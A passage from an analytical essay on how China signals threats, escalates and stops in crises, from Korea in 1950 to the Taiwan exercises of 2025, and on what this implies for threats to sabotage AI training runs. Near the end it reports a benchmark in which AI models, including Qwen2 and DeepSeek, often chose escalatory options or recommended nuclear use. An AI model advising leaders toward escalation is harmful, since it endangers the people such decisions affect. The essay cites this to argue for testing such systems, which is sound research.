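4. "China's forbearance has limits".
5. The other side will get the punishment it deserves.
6. It should not complain later that China gave no clear warning.
7. China has run out of patience and must counterattack.

China used this system before it invaded Vietnam in February 1979. In July 1978 officials in two Chinese border provinces protested about incidents on the frontier. People's Daily published its first authoritative comment on 4 September, and in late October the Foreign Ministry began issuing "strong protests" in its own name. On 7 November the ministry said that Hanoi should not mistake China's restraint for weakness. Three days later an editorial asked how far Hanoi would go. On 25 December another editorial, "Our Forbearance Is Limited", told the Vietnamese not to complain later about a lack of warning. The PLA attacked 54 days after that editorial,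 and Godwin and Miller think Beijing had already decided to fight by the time it appeared.

Yet the protests, taken literally, were a misleading guide to the dispute. They were about border incidents, but their language hardened when Vietnam signed an alliance with the Soviet Union in November and again when it launched a full-scale assault on Cambodia, China's ally, in December. Beijing was using the border to put pressure on Hanoi over both, and might have invaded even if Vietnam had stopped every border incident.

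Most threatening language from China is much less serious than this. In May 2021 Hu Xijin, then editor of the nationalist tabloid Global Times, tweeted that Chinese missiles would probably hit bases in Australia if Australian troops fought in the Taiwan Strait. RAND's *The Signal and the Noise* (2021) uses his threat to demonstrate a set of six questions for analysts:

- Has the foreign ministry, the defence ministry or a higher body issued a warning?
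- Have trusted intermediaries, such as former officials, passed on the same message?
- Has China applied several rounds of economic or other non-military pressure?
- Has it moved forces closer?
- Has it held exercises nearby?
- Has it tested weapons that it would need for this conflict?

Hu's threat got one partial yes, because China had been restricting Australian trade, though over other disputes. The RAND researchers judged it very unlikely to be an official signal. They also found that China's basic approach to signalling had not changed, despite its stronger forces and its use of social media. That continuity is some reason to apply Godwin and Miller's findings, which end in 2004, to the Xi era.

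### The eight signalling methods

Words are only the lowest step on the PLA's own escalation ladder. Johnston takes the following list from *Science of Strategy*, a work by the PLA's National Defense University, which ranks eight methods of signalling from least to most escalatory:

1. Public statements that China is willing to use force
2. Raising the readiness of weapons
3. Publicised exercises that display strength
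4. Redeploying forces
5. Raising military alert levels
6. Attacks on the adversary's information systems, including cyberattacks
7. Weapons tests and disruption of the adversary's military movements
8. Limited attacks as warnings

Johnston thinks any step from the fifth upwards could be particularly escalatory, because other governments would probably see it as a dramatic change in Chinese policy. The sixth step is the most awkward for AI deterrence, because a Chinese planner following this list could regard a cyberattack as a milder warning than a missile test, while the Americans targeted might think a war had started.

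The eighth step is also easy to misread. In *Managing Conflict*, Kaufman and Hartnett (2016) studied more than two dozen PLA works for the Center for Naval Analyses. Some PLA authors describe a "quasi-war" in which armed forces are already operating but neither country considers itself at war. They suggest that a limited strike at this stage could clarify the situation or persuade the other side to back down. The same strike would also prepare the PLA to win if war came. Kaufman and Hartnett found nothing in these works to help an outsider tell the two purposes apart. They were unsure how far the PLA had turned such ideas into doctrine.

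One PLA work on missile campaigns proposes an even riskier step, launching an intercontinental missile with a non-nuclear warhead as a deterrent. Sundquist (2024) considers this potentially reckless and attributes it to Chinese confidence that a crisis will stay below the nuclear threshold. American officers watching the launch could not tell whether the warhead was nuclear. Chinese officers may soon have a similar problem, since Erickson (2025) describes signs that China is moving towards "launch on warning", which means firing its own missiles before incoming ones land.

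### Inexorable momentum and deliberate ambiguity

Two ideas in Chinese military writing make these signals harder to interpret. One is *zaoshi*, or "creating inexorable momentum". The aim is to convince an adversary that China is certain to use decisive force unless the adversary backs down. The other is the PLA's concept of war control, which means limiting the scope and length of a conflict, partly through credible threats to escalate. In both cases, China shows that it is willing to escalate so that the other side will give up first.

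Chen Zhou, a strategist at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, argues that nuclear weapons frighten an enemy merely by existing but conventional weapons do not, so China has to demonstrate its conventional weapons. This helps to explain the missile tests. The danger is that the adversary has a similar theory. If Washington answers each Chinese step with a firmer one, the escalation will build and neither side will have a reason to stop. Johnston also warns that once either side has crossed a threshold of violence, Chinese leaders might see further escalation as a legitimate way to make the other side de-escalate.

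The other idea is that uncertainty makes an adversary cautious. Some PLA authors recommend confusing the enemy, at least at first, or sending an ambiguous signal to find out how much it will tolerate. Some strategists want China, as the weaker side, to hide its capabilities, which they call asymmetrical transparency. They argue that this does little harm because a weak state cannot plausibly threaten to defeat a strong one, so the few threats it does make should be easy to understand. Johnston warns that leaders who believe this will overestimate how clear they have been and underestimate how provocative they look.

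A National Defense University study advises leaders to hide their intentions but correct any misperception that hurts China. This is hard because leaders may not know what the other side has misperceived until it acts.

A government can appear determined to act while hiding when and how it will do so. China did this in 1979, when Hanoi knew that an attack was coming but not where or when. This combination works well before an invasion but is much less suited to preventing a war, because an opponent that wants to comply also needs to know what to stop doing and how long it has.

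The PLA term *weishe* is usually translated as "deterrence". *Understanding Weishe* (2025) treats it as part of a wider system of coercion, and Chinese strategists also use the word for compellence. An exercise that a PLA spokesman describes as deterrence may therefore be a demand that Taiwan or Washington undo something it has already done.

### Korea in 1950 and Vietnam in 1965

The standard example of a warning that nobody believed is from the Korean War. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and by the end of September American-led forces had driven it back towards the 38th parallel, the old dividing line between the two Koreas. China massed troops near the Korean border. On 30 September Premier Zhou Enlai said publicly that China would not tolerate the invasion of its neighbour. Shortly after midnight on 3 October he summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, and told him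 that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel, but not if only South Korean troops did.

India passed on the message within hours. It named a specific act, came from the premier and left Washington a way to comply, so by the usual standards it was a good warning. American officials discounted it anyway. Washington and Beijing had no diplomatic relations, and many in Washington thought Panikkar too sympathetic to Beijing to be a reliable messenger. China had just come out of a civil war, and fighting the United States looked irrational to them. Some officials suspected that China was bluffing to influence an upcoming United Nations vote.

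American troops crossed the parallel, and on 19 October the first large Chinese force secretly crossed the Yalu River into Korea. The secrecy gave China a military advantage but hid the best evidence that Zhou had meant his warning. Historians still argue over whether Mao would have stayed out if the Americans had stopped at the parallel, so China might have entered the war even if they had believed Zhou.

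Fifteen years later, China faced a similar problem in Vietnam and handled it better. According to Zhang Tuosheng's survey, translated by CSIS, Chinese leaders told Washington through several channels in the first half of 1965 that they did not want a war and would send no troops to South Vietnam. They said that if the Americans attacked the North only by air and sea, Chinese troops there would do no more than support the defenders, but that American ground forces must not cross the 17th parallel. China backed up these messages by openly deploying anti-aircraft and construction units to North Vietnam, where American bombing killed some of their members.

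The Americans noticed the messages, never invaded North Vietnam, and barred their aircraft from entering China on combat missions. Washington had other reasons for restraint, including fear of the Soviet Union, so the messages do not fully explain it. But they described in detail what China would refrain from doing, which Zhou's warning had mostly failed to do. They were also easier to believe because China had carried out its threat in Korea.

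### Shelling the offshore islands in 1954 and 1958

After losing the civil war in 1949, the Kuomintang government fled to Taiwan but kept several small islands near the mainland, which it used to launch raids and harass shipping. In 1954 it was seeking a defence treaty with the United States. Beijing began shelling Kinmen and Matsu that August and September, partly to prevent the treaty, and later captured other islands further north.

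The signal backfired. American leaders understood that Beijing was serious about Taiwan but drew the opposite conclusion from the one Beijing wanted. President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, who had not initially wanted a treaty, sent naval forces to the area and signed one in December. Beijing's one consolation was that the treaty did not clearly cover the offshore islands. The following year Washington threatened to use nuclear weapons. In April 1955 Zhou told a conference of Asian and African states in Bandung, Indonesia, that China did not want war with the United States and was willing to negotiate. The shelling soon stopped, and ambassadors from the two countries began talks that August.

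In August 1958 China started shelling Kinmen again, this time to stop the raids, to find out how far the treaty reached and perhaps to take the islands. The bombardment amounted to a blockade. Washington sent warships to escort Taiwanese supply vessels to Kinmen's harbour, and the two sides then communicated through their choice of targets. Chinese gunners fired at the Taiwanese ships but not the American ones, and the Americans did not fire at the mainland. Zhou offered talks in early September, and ambassadors met in Warsaw while the shelling went on.

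Chinese leaders concluded that the Americans would defend Taiwan but did not want to fight over the small islands or help the Kuomintang attack the mainland. Mao gave up his plan to capture Kinmen and Matsu, mainly because taking them might have made Taiwan's separation permanent. In October Beijing suspended the shelling and then limited it to odd-numbered days, which let China de-escalate without announcing that it had stopped. The shelling continued until 1979, usually with shells full of propaganda leaflets.

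### The missile tests of 1995 and 1996

The next crisis began over a US visa for Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, to visit his old university, Cornell. The Clinton administration had spent months telling Beijing that he could not come. Congress then voted almost unanimously for the visit, and on 22 May 1995 the State Department agreed to allow it. China's foreign minister protested the next day and warned of "grave consequences". The Foreign Ministry repeated the warning in a formal statement, two visiting Chinese delegations went home early, and a People's Daily commentator article followed on 26 May. Because all these warnings came after Washington had announced its decision, they were attempts at compellence, and they failed.

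Lee began his visit on 8 June. People's Daily said that Washington would pay a price, and Beijing recalled its ambassador and postponed talks with Taiwan. In early July it announced missile tests in the East China Sea, and in November it held amphibious landing exercises. The American response was mild. In December the aircraft carrier Nimitz and its escorts sailed through the Taiwan Strait without any public explanation.

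China planned another round of missile tests for March 1996, just before Taiwan's first direct presidential election. On 5 March it published the impact areas and the times and places of its exercises so that nobody would mistake them for an invasion. The PLA fired the first missiles, aimed at waters near Taiwan's two largest ports, the day before a senior Chinese diplomat, Liu Huaqiu, arrived in Washington for a scheduled visit. Liu assured the Americans that the tests were routine. Defense Secretary William Perry was furious, and the State Department called the tests "reckless and potentially dangerous". Beijing had expected Washington to send one carrier group, but it sent two.

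Liu's private reassurance was the right kind of message, but it was badly timed. It was probably true, as China did not invade, but calling the missiles routine contradicted their purpose, which was to frighten Taiwanese voters. Beijing wanted American officials to stay calm while they watched the same missiles. The exercises ended after the 23 March election, which Lee won.

Beijing used even stronger language in 1999, after Lee described relations with the mainland as "special state-to-state". On 10 August People's Daily printed an "observer" article, a form it had hardly used since the 1960s, and senior generals said the PLA was ready. But Clinton assured Jiang Zemin in September that American policy had not changed, an attempt to seat Taiwan at the United Nations failed, and the warnings faded within days. An analyst at the time could have found those weeks hard to distinguish from the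 prelude to the Vietnam war.

### Pelosi's visit and the exercises since

In July 2022 reports emerged that Nancy Pelosi planned to visit Taiwan. Chinese spokesmen objected, and on 28 July Xi told Joe Biden by phone that those who play with fire will perish by it. On 1 August a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that the PLA would not sit idly by. Both phrases are almost unchanged from China's earlier warnings.

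Washington read Beijing's signals fairly well. That same day a White House spokesman said publicly that China might fire missiles into the strait or around Taiwan. Pelosi landed in Taiwan on the night of 2 August, and Beijing immediately announced live-fire exercises in six zones around the island from 4 to 7 August. The PLA fired ballistic missiles on the first day, some of them over Taiwan. Five landed in Japan's exclusive economic zone, according to the Japanese government.

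China also suspended several military dialogues, which left less room for private reassurance, so the published exercise zones and dates had to provide some of it. Washington postponed an intercontinental missile test to avoid adding to the tension. The exercises ran a few days over schedule, and the PLA declared them complete on 10 August. Neither side had conceded anything. Pelosi had left Taiwan before the firing began, so Washington had nothing to undo.

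This was a serious signal by the standard of RAND's checklist. Beijing issued high-level warnings, blocked some Taiwanese exports, moved forces, held exercises and fired relevant weapons, but it did not attack. A high score on the checklist seems to show that Beijing means to punish its opponent in some way, but it is a much weaker guide to whether Beijing will go to war.

Large exercises around Taiwan have since become frequent. The PLA held one called Joint Sword in April 2023 and two more under that name in 2024, followed by Strait Thunder in April 2025 and Justice Mission in December 2025. In 2022 it gave nearly two days' notice, but it announced several of the later exercises on the morning they began. A Taiwanese official has since described manoeuvres by dozens of warships that Beijing did not announce.

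Repetition has made exercises less useful as warnings. If warships surround Taiwan several times a year, Washington can no longer infer from their presence that this dispute is different, and Beijing may have to use a stronger signal to be noticed. Frequent exercises also make a surprise attack easier because, as Godwin and Miller point out, troops that China mobilises to send a message are then in position to attack.

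### Hits and misreadings

Beijing's signalling worked most clearly in 1958, when both sides recognised the limits on each other's targets, and in 1965. Washington also predicted Beijing's response in 2022. In 1950 Washington dismissed a precise warning, and in 1954 it understood the signal but still did what Beijing was trying to prevent. In 1996 Beijing's missiles overshadowed its reassurance.

A threat is conditional, so China did not need to carry it out when the United States stayed south of the 17th parallel or when Clinton restated his Taiwan policy. Those quiet endings are therefore not evidence that Beijing usually bluffs. Cases in which the target went ahead despite the warning are more useful. China used similar language in these cases but responded very differently. It went to war in Korea, against India in 1962 and against Vietnam in 1979, but held military exercises after Lee's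 and Pelosi's visits.

Hindsight also makes the vocabulary look more precise than it was. Godwin and Miller could treat the editorial of 25 December 1978 as the moment of decision because they knew that an invasion followed, but an official in Hanoi had to guess. On balance, the signals have shown fairly well that Beijing was angry and roughly how important it considered the issue, but they have been a poor guide to what it would do and when.

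This falls short of what MAIM needs from a sabotage threat. An American company deciding whether to continue a training run depends on its government's estimate of *p*, the chance that China carries out successful sabotage. After the same Chinese statement, officials who remembered 1995 and 2022 might expect a show of force and little else, while those who remembered 1950 might expect war.

### What a warning about a training run would need

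Neither Beijing nor Washington has a settled vocabulary for threatening a rival's AI project. Washington has graded phrases, such as "all options are on the table", but has never applied them to a training run in a way a Chinese official would recognise. The old phrases might not transfer well to AI. "China's forbearance has limits" carries some weight because Beijing fought after using such language in 1962 and 1979, but nobody has yet carried out a publicly acknowledged threat against an AI laboratory.

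Space, another field with little crisis history, is a discouraging comparison. According to Breaking Defense, RAND researchers found in a 2024 study that the PLA was more willing than a decade earlier to take provocative risks in space, and less willing to talk to the American military about them, even in a crisis. The PLA could develop similar habits in AI unless the two governments agree on better practices first.

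The two governments would first have to define the act a warning is meant to deter. In 1950 and 1965 the red line was a parallel on a map, and both armies could tell when troops had crossed it. "Dangerous AI development" has no such boundary. A usable warning might refer to a training run above a stated amount of computing power, or to a fleet of AI systems doing research without human approval. The governments would need to agree on the Chinese and English terms in advance to avoid repeating the argument over "sorry" during an emergency. They would also need some way to check whether the line had been crossed.

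The weight of a warning also depends on who issues it. Washington might take a complaint about an American model for a trade dispute if it came from China's internet regulator, but the same complaint would look far more serious if it came from the Foreign Ministry and then from Xi. Each government could tell the other which office would issue a formal AI warning and which statements to ignore. This would take little effort, and it would make either side less likely to mistake the words of a belligerent newspaper editor or a company executive for an official warning.

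There should also be visible steps between a statement and an attack. Recalling an ambassador or restricting exports would be suitable, since both are public, attributable and reversible. A cyberattack is a poor early step, although it is on the PLA's list, because an unexplained failure at a data centre would resemble the secret crossing of the Yalu more than the messages of 1965.

Any threat would need to come with a promise. If Beijing demanded a pause in one American training run, it should also say that it had no objection to the company's other work, that it would accept a particular form of inspection and that it would not attack during an agreed period. Washington would have to give the same assurances if it made such a demand of a Chinese laboratory. Each government should offer them before any show of force and through someone the other trusts, as Liu's and Panikkar's experiences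 both suggest.

Signaling this way takes time. China spent almost seven months moving from provincial protests to the invasion of Vietnam, and even the last clear warning came nearly eight weeks before the attack. Rapid AI self-improvement might leave time for only one message, and the recipient would have no earlier ones to compare it with. The two governments would therefore need to use this vocabulary of warnings in smaller disputes before either needed it in a large one.

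## When Beijing escalates and how it stops

Beijing's warnings are a poor guide to what it will do, so researchers have also counted its past actions. China seems to have used force more readily over territory than over other matters, but the evidence is weaker than the commonly cited percentages suggest.

### Counting crises and disputes

Johnston found that China responded mainly with violence in 50 per cent of its crises over territory and 33 per cent of its other crises. These figures come from only 14 crises in the International Crisis Behavior project's data, which at the time ran to 2007. Since most of the 14 concerned territory, the percentages imply four of eight territorial crises and two of six others.

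A sample this small supports very little. If the type of dispute made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance nearly half the time. One more violent crisis among the six would have eliminated the gap. The sample is also old, since China's crises were most frequent in the 1950s, over Korea and Taiwan, and in the 1980s, over Vietnam.

The International Crisis Behavior project now has newer data than Johnston used. Its *Version 16* covers 512 crises worldwide from 1918 to 2021 and revises some earlier cases, so repeating his calculation might change even the old figures. But the database leaves out many of the confrontations that matter most here. Kai He, in *China's foreign policy crises after the Cold War*, points out that it excludes the 1999 embassy bombing and the 2001 aircraft collision, probably because neither came close enough to war. He calls such cases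 "near crises", and researchers have since compiled a separate dataset of them.

Johnston had used a larger set of cases in *China's Militarized Interstate Dispute Behaviour 1949–1992* (1998). A militarised dispute is a confrontation in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, so the category includes minor border shootings. In the data, each state's conduct is rated from 1 (no military response) to 5 (war). China's average was higher than the norm, and a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 80 times. The American average was lower than the norm. Johnston warned that the number of disputes does not show who started them, so a country with many disputes is not necessarily aggressive.

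Johnston's result depends on data that other researchers have since criticised. He assumed that coding errors were random and would cancel out. *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data* changed more than 72 per cent of the original records and recommended removing 373 disputes, almost 15 per cent of the total. Gibler and Miller (2023) then built a replacement, the *Militarized Interstate Confrontations (MIC) Dataset*, covering 1816 to 2014. The 1998 figures cannot establish whether China was unusually hostile, though it might still look so in the corrected data.

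China looks more restrained if one counts every territorial dispute, including those that never became crises. Fravel (2007) found in *Power Shifts and Escalation* that China had been in 23 such disputes with its neighbours since 1949 and had used force in six, or about a quarter. This is compatible with Johnston's 50 per cent, which applies only once a dispute has become a crisis. The crisis figure is more relevant to planning for a confrontation over AI, but it is less reliable.

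Kai He, writing in about 2015, found that China had been in no overt military conflict with another state since the end of the Cold War. Beijing sometimes gave way, as in 1993, when Washington accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying materials for chemical weapons to Iran. Chinese leaders thought the United States had no legal right to inspect the ship, but they allowed a full inspection, which found no such materials. The case is encouraging for anyone who hopes to inspect Chinese data centres, but China was much weaker in 1993, and its leaders could expect an inspection to embarrass Washington if they knew the cargo was harmless.

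### When force becomes more likely

Chinese officials and analysts have implied to Johnston that a territorial crisis changes once the other side takes the "first shot". This could be a literal warning shot, or the arrival of navy ships where both sides had been using coast guard vessels. A threat to China's actual control of territory could have the same effect. Chinese leaders might then stop trying to manage the crisis and escalate to dominate it, while describing their own use of force as a second strike.

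This rule restrains Beijing only if its leaders define a first shot narrowly, and they have not always done so. China described its attacks on India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979 as counterattacks in self-defence. In 1989 an article in a Chinese military journal argued for applying the second-strike principle flexibly and "exploiting the first opportunity to defeat the enemy". Johnston noted in his 1998 study that the Chinese for that last phrase is very close to the term for pre-emption.

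Leaders may also fight because they expect their position to get worse, as in the Chinese saying that fighting later is not as good as fighting earlier. Fravel argues that a state's bargaining power in a land dispute depends on how much of the contested area it controls and how much military power it can use there. When its bargaining power declines, its leaders become pessimistic about getting the land and have a reason to seize it or show their resolve while they still can. Fravel found that such declines explain most of China's uses of force over territory.

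Johnston thinks there have been too few cases since Mao's death to tell whether Chinese leaders still think this way. PLA authors also give contrary advice. Kaufman and Hartnett found that they consistently argue for delaying a war until the country is ready to seize the initiative and win, but do not discuss how to fight one unprepared. These PLA authors therefore offer little guidance to a government that is losing ground and is not ready to fight.

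Another reason for using force is the belief that a small amount can resolve a crisis on good terms. Yu Qiaohua, the National Defense University specialist, argues that blockades, quarantines and even attacks can be useful within limits, an approach he calls using crisis to respond to crisis. He admits it can also trap a country in a cycle of escalation. Specialists at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies are more cautious, arguing that China cannot use force as a first resort against the United States, even over Taiwan, because the Americans are stronger. That argument weakens as the PLA grows.

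Laird (2017) found in *War Control* that PLA strategists believe commanders can keep a war limited if they follow the right principles, and that better surveillance and precision weapons have made this easier. The strategists want to limit war mainly because it could damage the economy and threaten the party's legitimacy, and secondarily because they fear nuclear escalation.

Laird found nothing in these writings that recognized a crisis might escalate by accident. Kaufman and Hartnett found growing awareness of this risk in parts of the PLA, but no sign that the writers thought China's own operations could cause it. Their account is probably more reliable, since they read more widely and Laird does not read Chinese. On either account, a PLA planner trained on this literature might expect a limited strike to stay limited and be surprised by the American response.

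### Stopping without an agreement in 1962 and 1979

The PLA writers whom Kaufman and Hartnett studied prefer to end a conflict quickly and to China's advantage. If China can't win, they accept compromise to limit its losses. In its wars with India and Vietnam, Beijing simply announced that it was stopping.

The PLA attacked Indian positions in the Himalayas on 20 October 1962. It paused after a few days while Zhou Enlai proposed talks, and attacked again in mid-November after India rejected his terms. Indian defences in the east collapsed. On 21 November Beijing announced a ceasefire and said it would withdraw its troops to 20 kilometres behind the line it claimed the two armies had held in November 1959. China gave up the land it had captured in the east but kept Aksai Chin, a western plateau crossed by its road between Xinjiang and Tibet. India never formally accepted the terms, but it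 did not resume the war.

China invaded Vietnam on 17 February 1979. Its leaders said from the start that they meant to teach Vietnam a lesson. After capturing the provincial capital of Lang Son, China announced on 5 March that it had achieved its aims and was withdrawing, and its troops had left by mid-March. Yet Vietnamese troops stayed in Cambodia for another ten years, and China and Vietnam kept fighting along their border for much of the 1980s.

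A country that goes to war to teach a lesson can decide for itself when the lesson is over. Beijing didn't need India or Vietnam to concede anything before it stopped. Each time it stopped just after a victory, which made it hard to argue that it had been forced to. It also had practical reasons to stop. Winter was closing the Himalayan passes in 1962, and a longer war in 1979 might have brought in the Soviet Union, Vietnam's ally.

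These precedents may not apply to a conflict with the United States. China could withdraw from India and Vietnam without much fear of a counter-invasion, and neither country had nuclear weapons. If China attacked American data centres and then declared the matter closed, Washington could still retaliate.

### Negotiated disengagement at Doklam and in Ladakh

In June 2017 Chinese troops began extending a road on Doklam, a plateau that both China and Bhutan claim, and Indian soldiers crossed the border to stop them. China insisted for weeks that India must withdraw first, while Chinese newspapers reminded India of its defeat in 1962. On 28 August the two governments announced the end of the standoff. India said both sides had disengaged, while China said that the Indian troops had left and that its own would continue to patrol. China did not say that it had stopped work on the disputed stretch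 of road. Both leaders had faced a deadline because Xi was about to host the Indian prime minister at a summit.

The next confrontation was in Ladakh, along the Line of Actual Control, the unofficial and disputed boundary between the two armies. In early June 2020 they began pulling back from some forward positions, and China's Foreign Ministry announced a "positive consensus" on easing the situation, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Simmering Boundary*. But on 15 June, soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan valley, and twenty Indians died.

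The deaths occurred after both sides had agreed to de-escalate, so even a genuine agreement between governments can fail if troops disagree about who should move and how far. But the fighting stayed local. Soldiers followed earlier agreements not to use firearms near the line, which probably kept the brawl from becoming a battle. Their restraint is one of the better arguments for agreeing on limits before a crisis.

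The armies disengaged slowly after Galwan, one location at a time, starting with Galwan itself in July 2020. In February 2021 they withdrew from the shores of Pangong Lake, which accounted for a quarter of the more than 1,000 Chinese crossings India recorded between 2015 and 2019. They did not agree on patrols in the last two disputed areas until October 2024.

Beijing controlled the news at home. It said nothing specific about Chinese deaths for eight months, then named four soldiers. Police detained several people who questioned the official account online, and a court sent one blogger to prison for eight months. Without known casualties, there was less public anger for the government to satisfy. This follows the advice of Chinese crisis specialists, who want the state to guide the media so that a foreign crisis does not become a domestic one. But they also see uses for publicity. Yu suggests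 stirring up national indignation to put psychological pressure on an enemy, which would make it harder for Beijing to back down later.

### Whether public opinion prevents China from backing down

Surveys differ on how hawkish the Chinese public is. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss compared five surveys and found attitudes more hawkish than dovish, especially among internet users and elites, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *China five surveys of the day* (2018). Younger people may also be more hawkish than their elders. But the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Chinese Public Opinion on the East China and South China Seas* reports that respondents in a survey of 1,413 adults in five cities preferred peaceful solutions to maritime disputes.

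These results differ partly because people can support several policies at once. In a survey covered by The Diplomat's *A Glimpse Into Chinese Nationalism* (2014), over 57 per cent accepted a negotiated compromise and 61 per cent accepted United Nations arbitration, yet 41 per cent also wanted the option of sending troops over the Senkaku or Diaoyu Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Support for force also seems to depend on the expected result. Davies, Edney and Wang found in *Support for Military Intervention in the Diaoyu/Senkaku Islands* that people who disliked Japan's government or thought China would win were much more likely to favour sending the navy. By the same reasoning, a conflict with the United States would probably have less support.

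Experiments are better at showing how opinion might change in a crisis, because researchers can vary what respondents read and compare their answers. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, presented Chinese respondents in 2015 with a hypothetical conflict with Japan. Support for fighting fell when Chinese leaders did one of the following:

- threatened economic sanctions instead of force
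- appealed to China's identity as a peaceful nation
- accepted UN mediation
- pointed out what a war would cost the economy

American military threats could have the opposite effect, making respondents more hostile and de-escalation harder.

Weiss and Allan Dafoe studied rhetoric in two survey experiments published in 2019. Respondents disapproved more when their government explicitly threatened force and then did nothing, so a clear threat made backing down politically riskier. But they approved of vague threats that weren't carried out, and of restraint when leaders promised success later. This may help explain why Beijing so often warns of unspecified consequences. In a later study of provocation, Dafoe, Weiss and two co-authors found that hostile foreign incidents increased Chinese respondents' resolve.

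This reaction also occurs in the United States. Researchers who ran matching experiments in both countries found that each public reacted as the security dilemma predicts, with alarm at steps the other country takes for its own safety. Their summary, in the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* listing, adds that asking people to take the other side's perspective can backfire if they feel their identity or goals are threatened.

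Nationalist anger in China can also harden opinion abroad. Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, surveyed 799 foreign policy experts, mostly from the Indo-Pacific. American experts were the most confident that China would back down in a crisis handled privately. When Chubb added Chinese public opinion to the scenario, they were among those more likely to raise their estimate of China's resolve. However, China's publicity was more likely to make the experts favour standing firm or a military response than caution and compromise. Publicising popular anger can therefore make Beijing's threats more believable without winning the concession it wants.

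Together, the experiments give moderate support to the claim that foreign pressure hardens Chinese resolve, at least among the public and when the pressure is military. They are much weaker evidence of how leaders decide. Respondents reacted to short scenarios, mostly about territory, and some may have given politically safe answers. Chinese leaders can also censor news, choose vague language and explain restraint in terms that people accept. Public opinion probably makes backing down politically riskier for them, particularly after a public ultimatum, but rarely impossible.

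### Escalation in a conflict over AI

If Washington sabotaged a Chinese AI laboratory, Beijing could call that the first shot. Cyber sabotage is especially risky because the two countries disagree about how easily an attacker can be identified. Johnston reports that PLA specialists think it is very hard, whereas American specialists are more confident. Both sides might therefore underestimate the risks they are taking, with Chinese officers attacking because they expect to remain anonymous and Americans retaliating because they are sure they know who did it.

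Window logic supports the forecast by MAIM's proponents that a country will attack a rival that is about to build superintelligence. If Chinese leaders thought American companies were months away from a permanent advantage, they would be in roughly the position in which Fravel finds that China tends to use force. But sabotage might only delay an American project, whereas in a land dispute China could seize territory and keep it. Sabotage would also give Washington a reason to retaliate. PLA authors who advise waiting until victory is likely could object that China would be acting from weakness.

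This means the threat of sabotage may be least stable when the United States is furthest ahead. Information that makes China's position look less hopeless, such as credible assurances about how Washington would use its lead, could reduce Beijing's incentive to act early, while louder threats would probably increase it.

Leaders might also consult AI systems about what to do, and models can favour escalation. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* describes a benchmark, built with the company Scale AI, in which models chose between policies in foreign policy crises, producing 66,473 data points. The Chinese model Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45 per cent of the time. CSIS emphasises the danger from Chinese models, but the American models Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were about as escalatory in this benchmark. In a follow-up study of seven models in nuclear scenarios,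 the Chinese model DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10 per cent of the time. DeepSeek and Qwen each threatened nuclear use about 20 per cent of the time, more than the others. Several of the models are at least two years old, and choosing from set options is very different from advising a leader who can ask questions and ignore the answer. The results are a good reason to test such systems before governments rely on them, but they are not evidence of how Beijing would behave.

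The way Beijing has ended past confrontations suggests how Washington could make it easier for China to halt a dangerous training run. China could announce that it had completed a stage of research and was pausing for a safety review, much as it declared its aims achieved in 1979. American officials would need to accept that announcement without claiming victory, and check privately that the run had stopped. The two governments could also pause work one data centre at a time, much as the Chinese and Indian armies pulled back in stages in Ladakh. But the Ladakh process took more than four years, and the clash at Galwan shows that the people carrying out a pause need precise instructions, including which machines to switch off and who may verify the shutdown.

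## How China has responded to threats against its strategic programmes

The closest precedents for a threat to sabotage China's AI development involve its nuclear weapons programme. The United States considered attacking that programme in 1963 and 1964, and the Soviet Union hinted in 1969 that it might do so. Recent cyber operations resemble AI sabotage more closely in method, but governments keep most of them secret.

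### American plans to stop the Chinese bomb

Mao ordered a full-scale nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, during the first crisis over the offshore islands. By early 1963 President John F. Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be intolerable. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace the responses his administration considered. One official remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities.

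In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to make China accept a nuclear test ban. The list, which looks much like MAIM's escalation ladder, included sabotage by agents from Taiwan, blockades, conventional air attacks on nuclear sites and a tactical nuclear strike on one target. But General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, advised that overt force was unrealistic. He warned that China might sign a treaty under pressure and then break it, and that an American attack without Soviet support could well bring retaliation and escalation.

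Kennedy therefore sought Soviet cooperation. In July he told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. He said the bomb would make China more restrained, because countries without such weapons shouted the loudest.

Taiwan was the next possible partner. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, asked for American aircraft and technical help for a commando raid. Kennedy doubted that 300 to 500 men could reach a site as remote as Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, before Chinese defenders shot down their planes. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the CIA's failed 1961 invasion of Cuba. Planning still continued, and by mid-December the Joint Chiefs had drawn up a plan for a conventional air attack. It needed so many flights that they suggested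 studying a nuclear attack as well.

### Why Washington did not attack

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, was the first civilian official to analyse the prospect of a Chinese bomb in detail. In October 1963 he concluded that it would not change the balance of power in Asia. He expected Beijing to reserve its weapons for deterring an attack on its own territory, because American forces could hit China but China could not hit the United States.

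In April 1964 he compared four ways of attacking the programme. The United States had no agents in China who could sabotage the plants, and Taiwan could not mount an air raid alone. An American air attack would take many flights. A team of 100 Taiwanese commandos could seriously damage a plant but not destroy it completely, and hitting several plants at nearly the same time would be hard.

Success would have had real benefits, since India and possibly Japan would have lost an immediate reason to build their own bombs. Robert Johnson still advised against an unprovoked attack, for several reasons:

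- American intelligence might not have found all the important sites.
- An attack would probably delay the programme by only four or five years.
- China would probably rebuild underground, with stronger air defences.
- It might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia.
- Other governments would condemn the United States.

He was more open to an attack if China first invaded a neighbour. He warned that even then, Beijing or Moscow could mistake a limited raid for the start of a much larger war.

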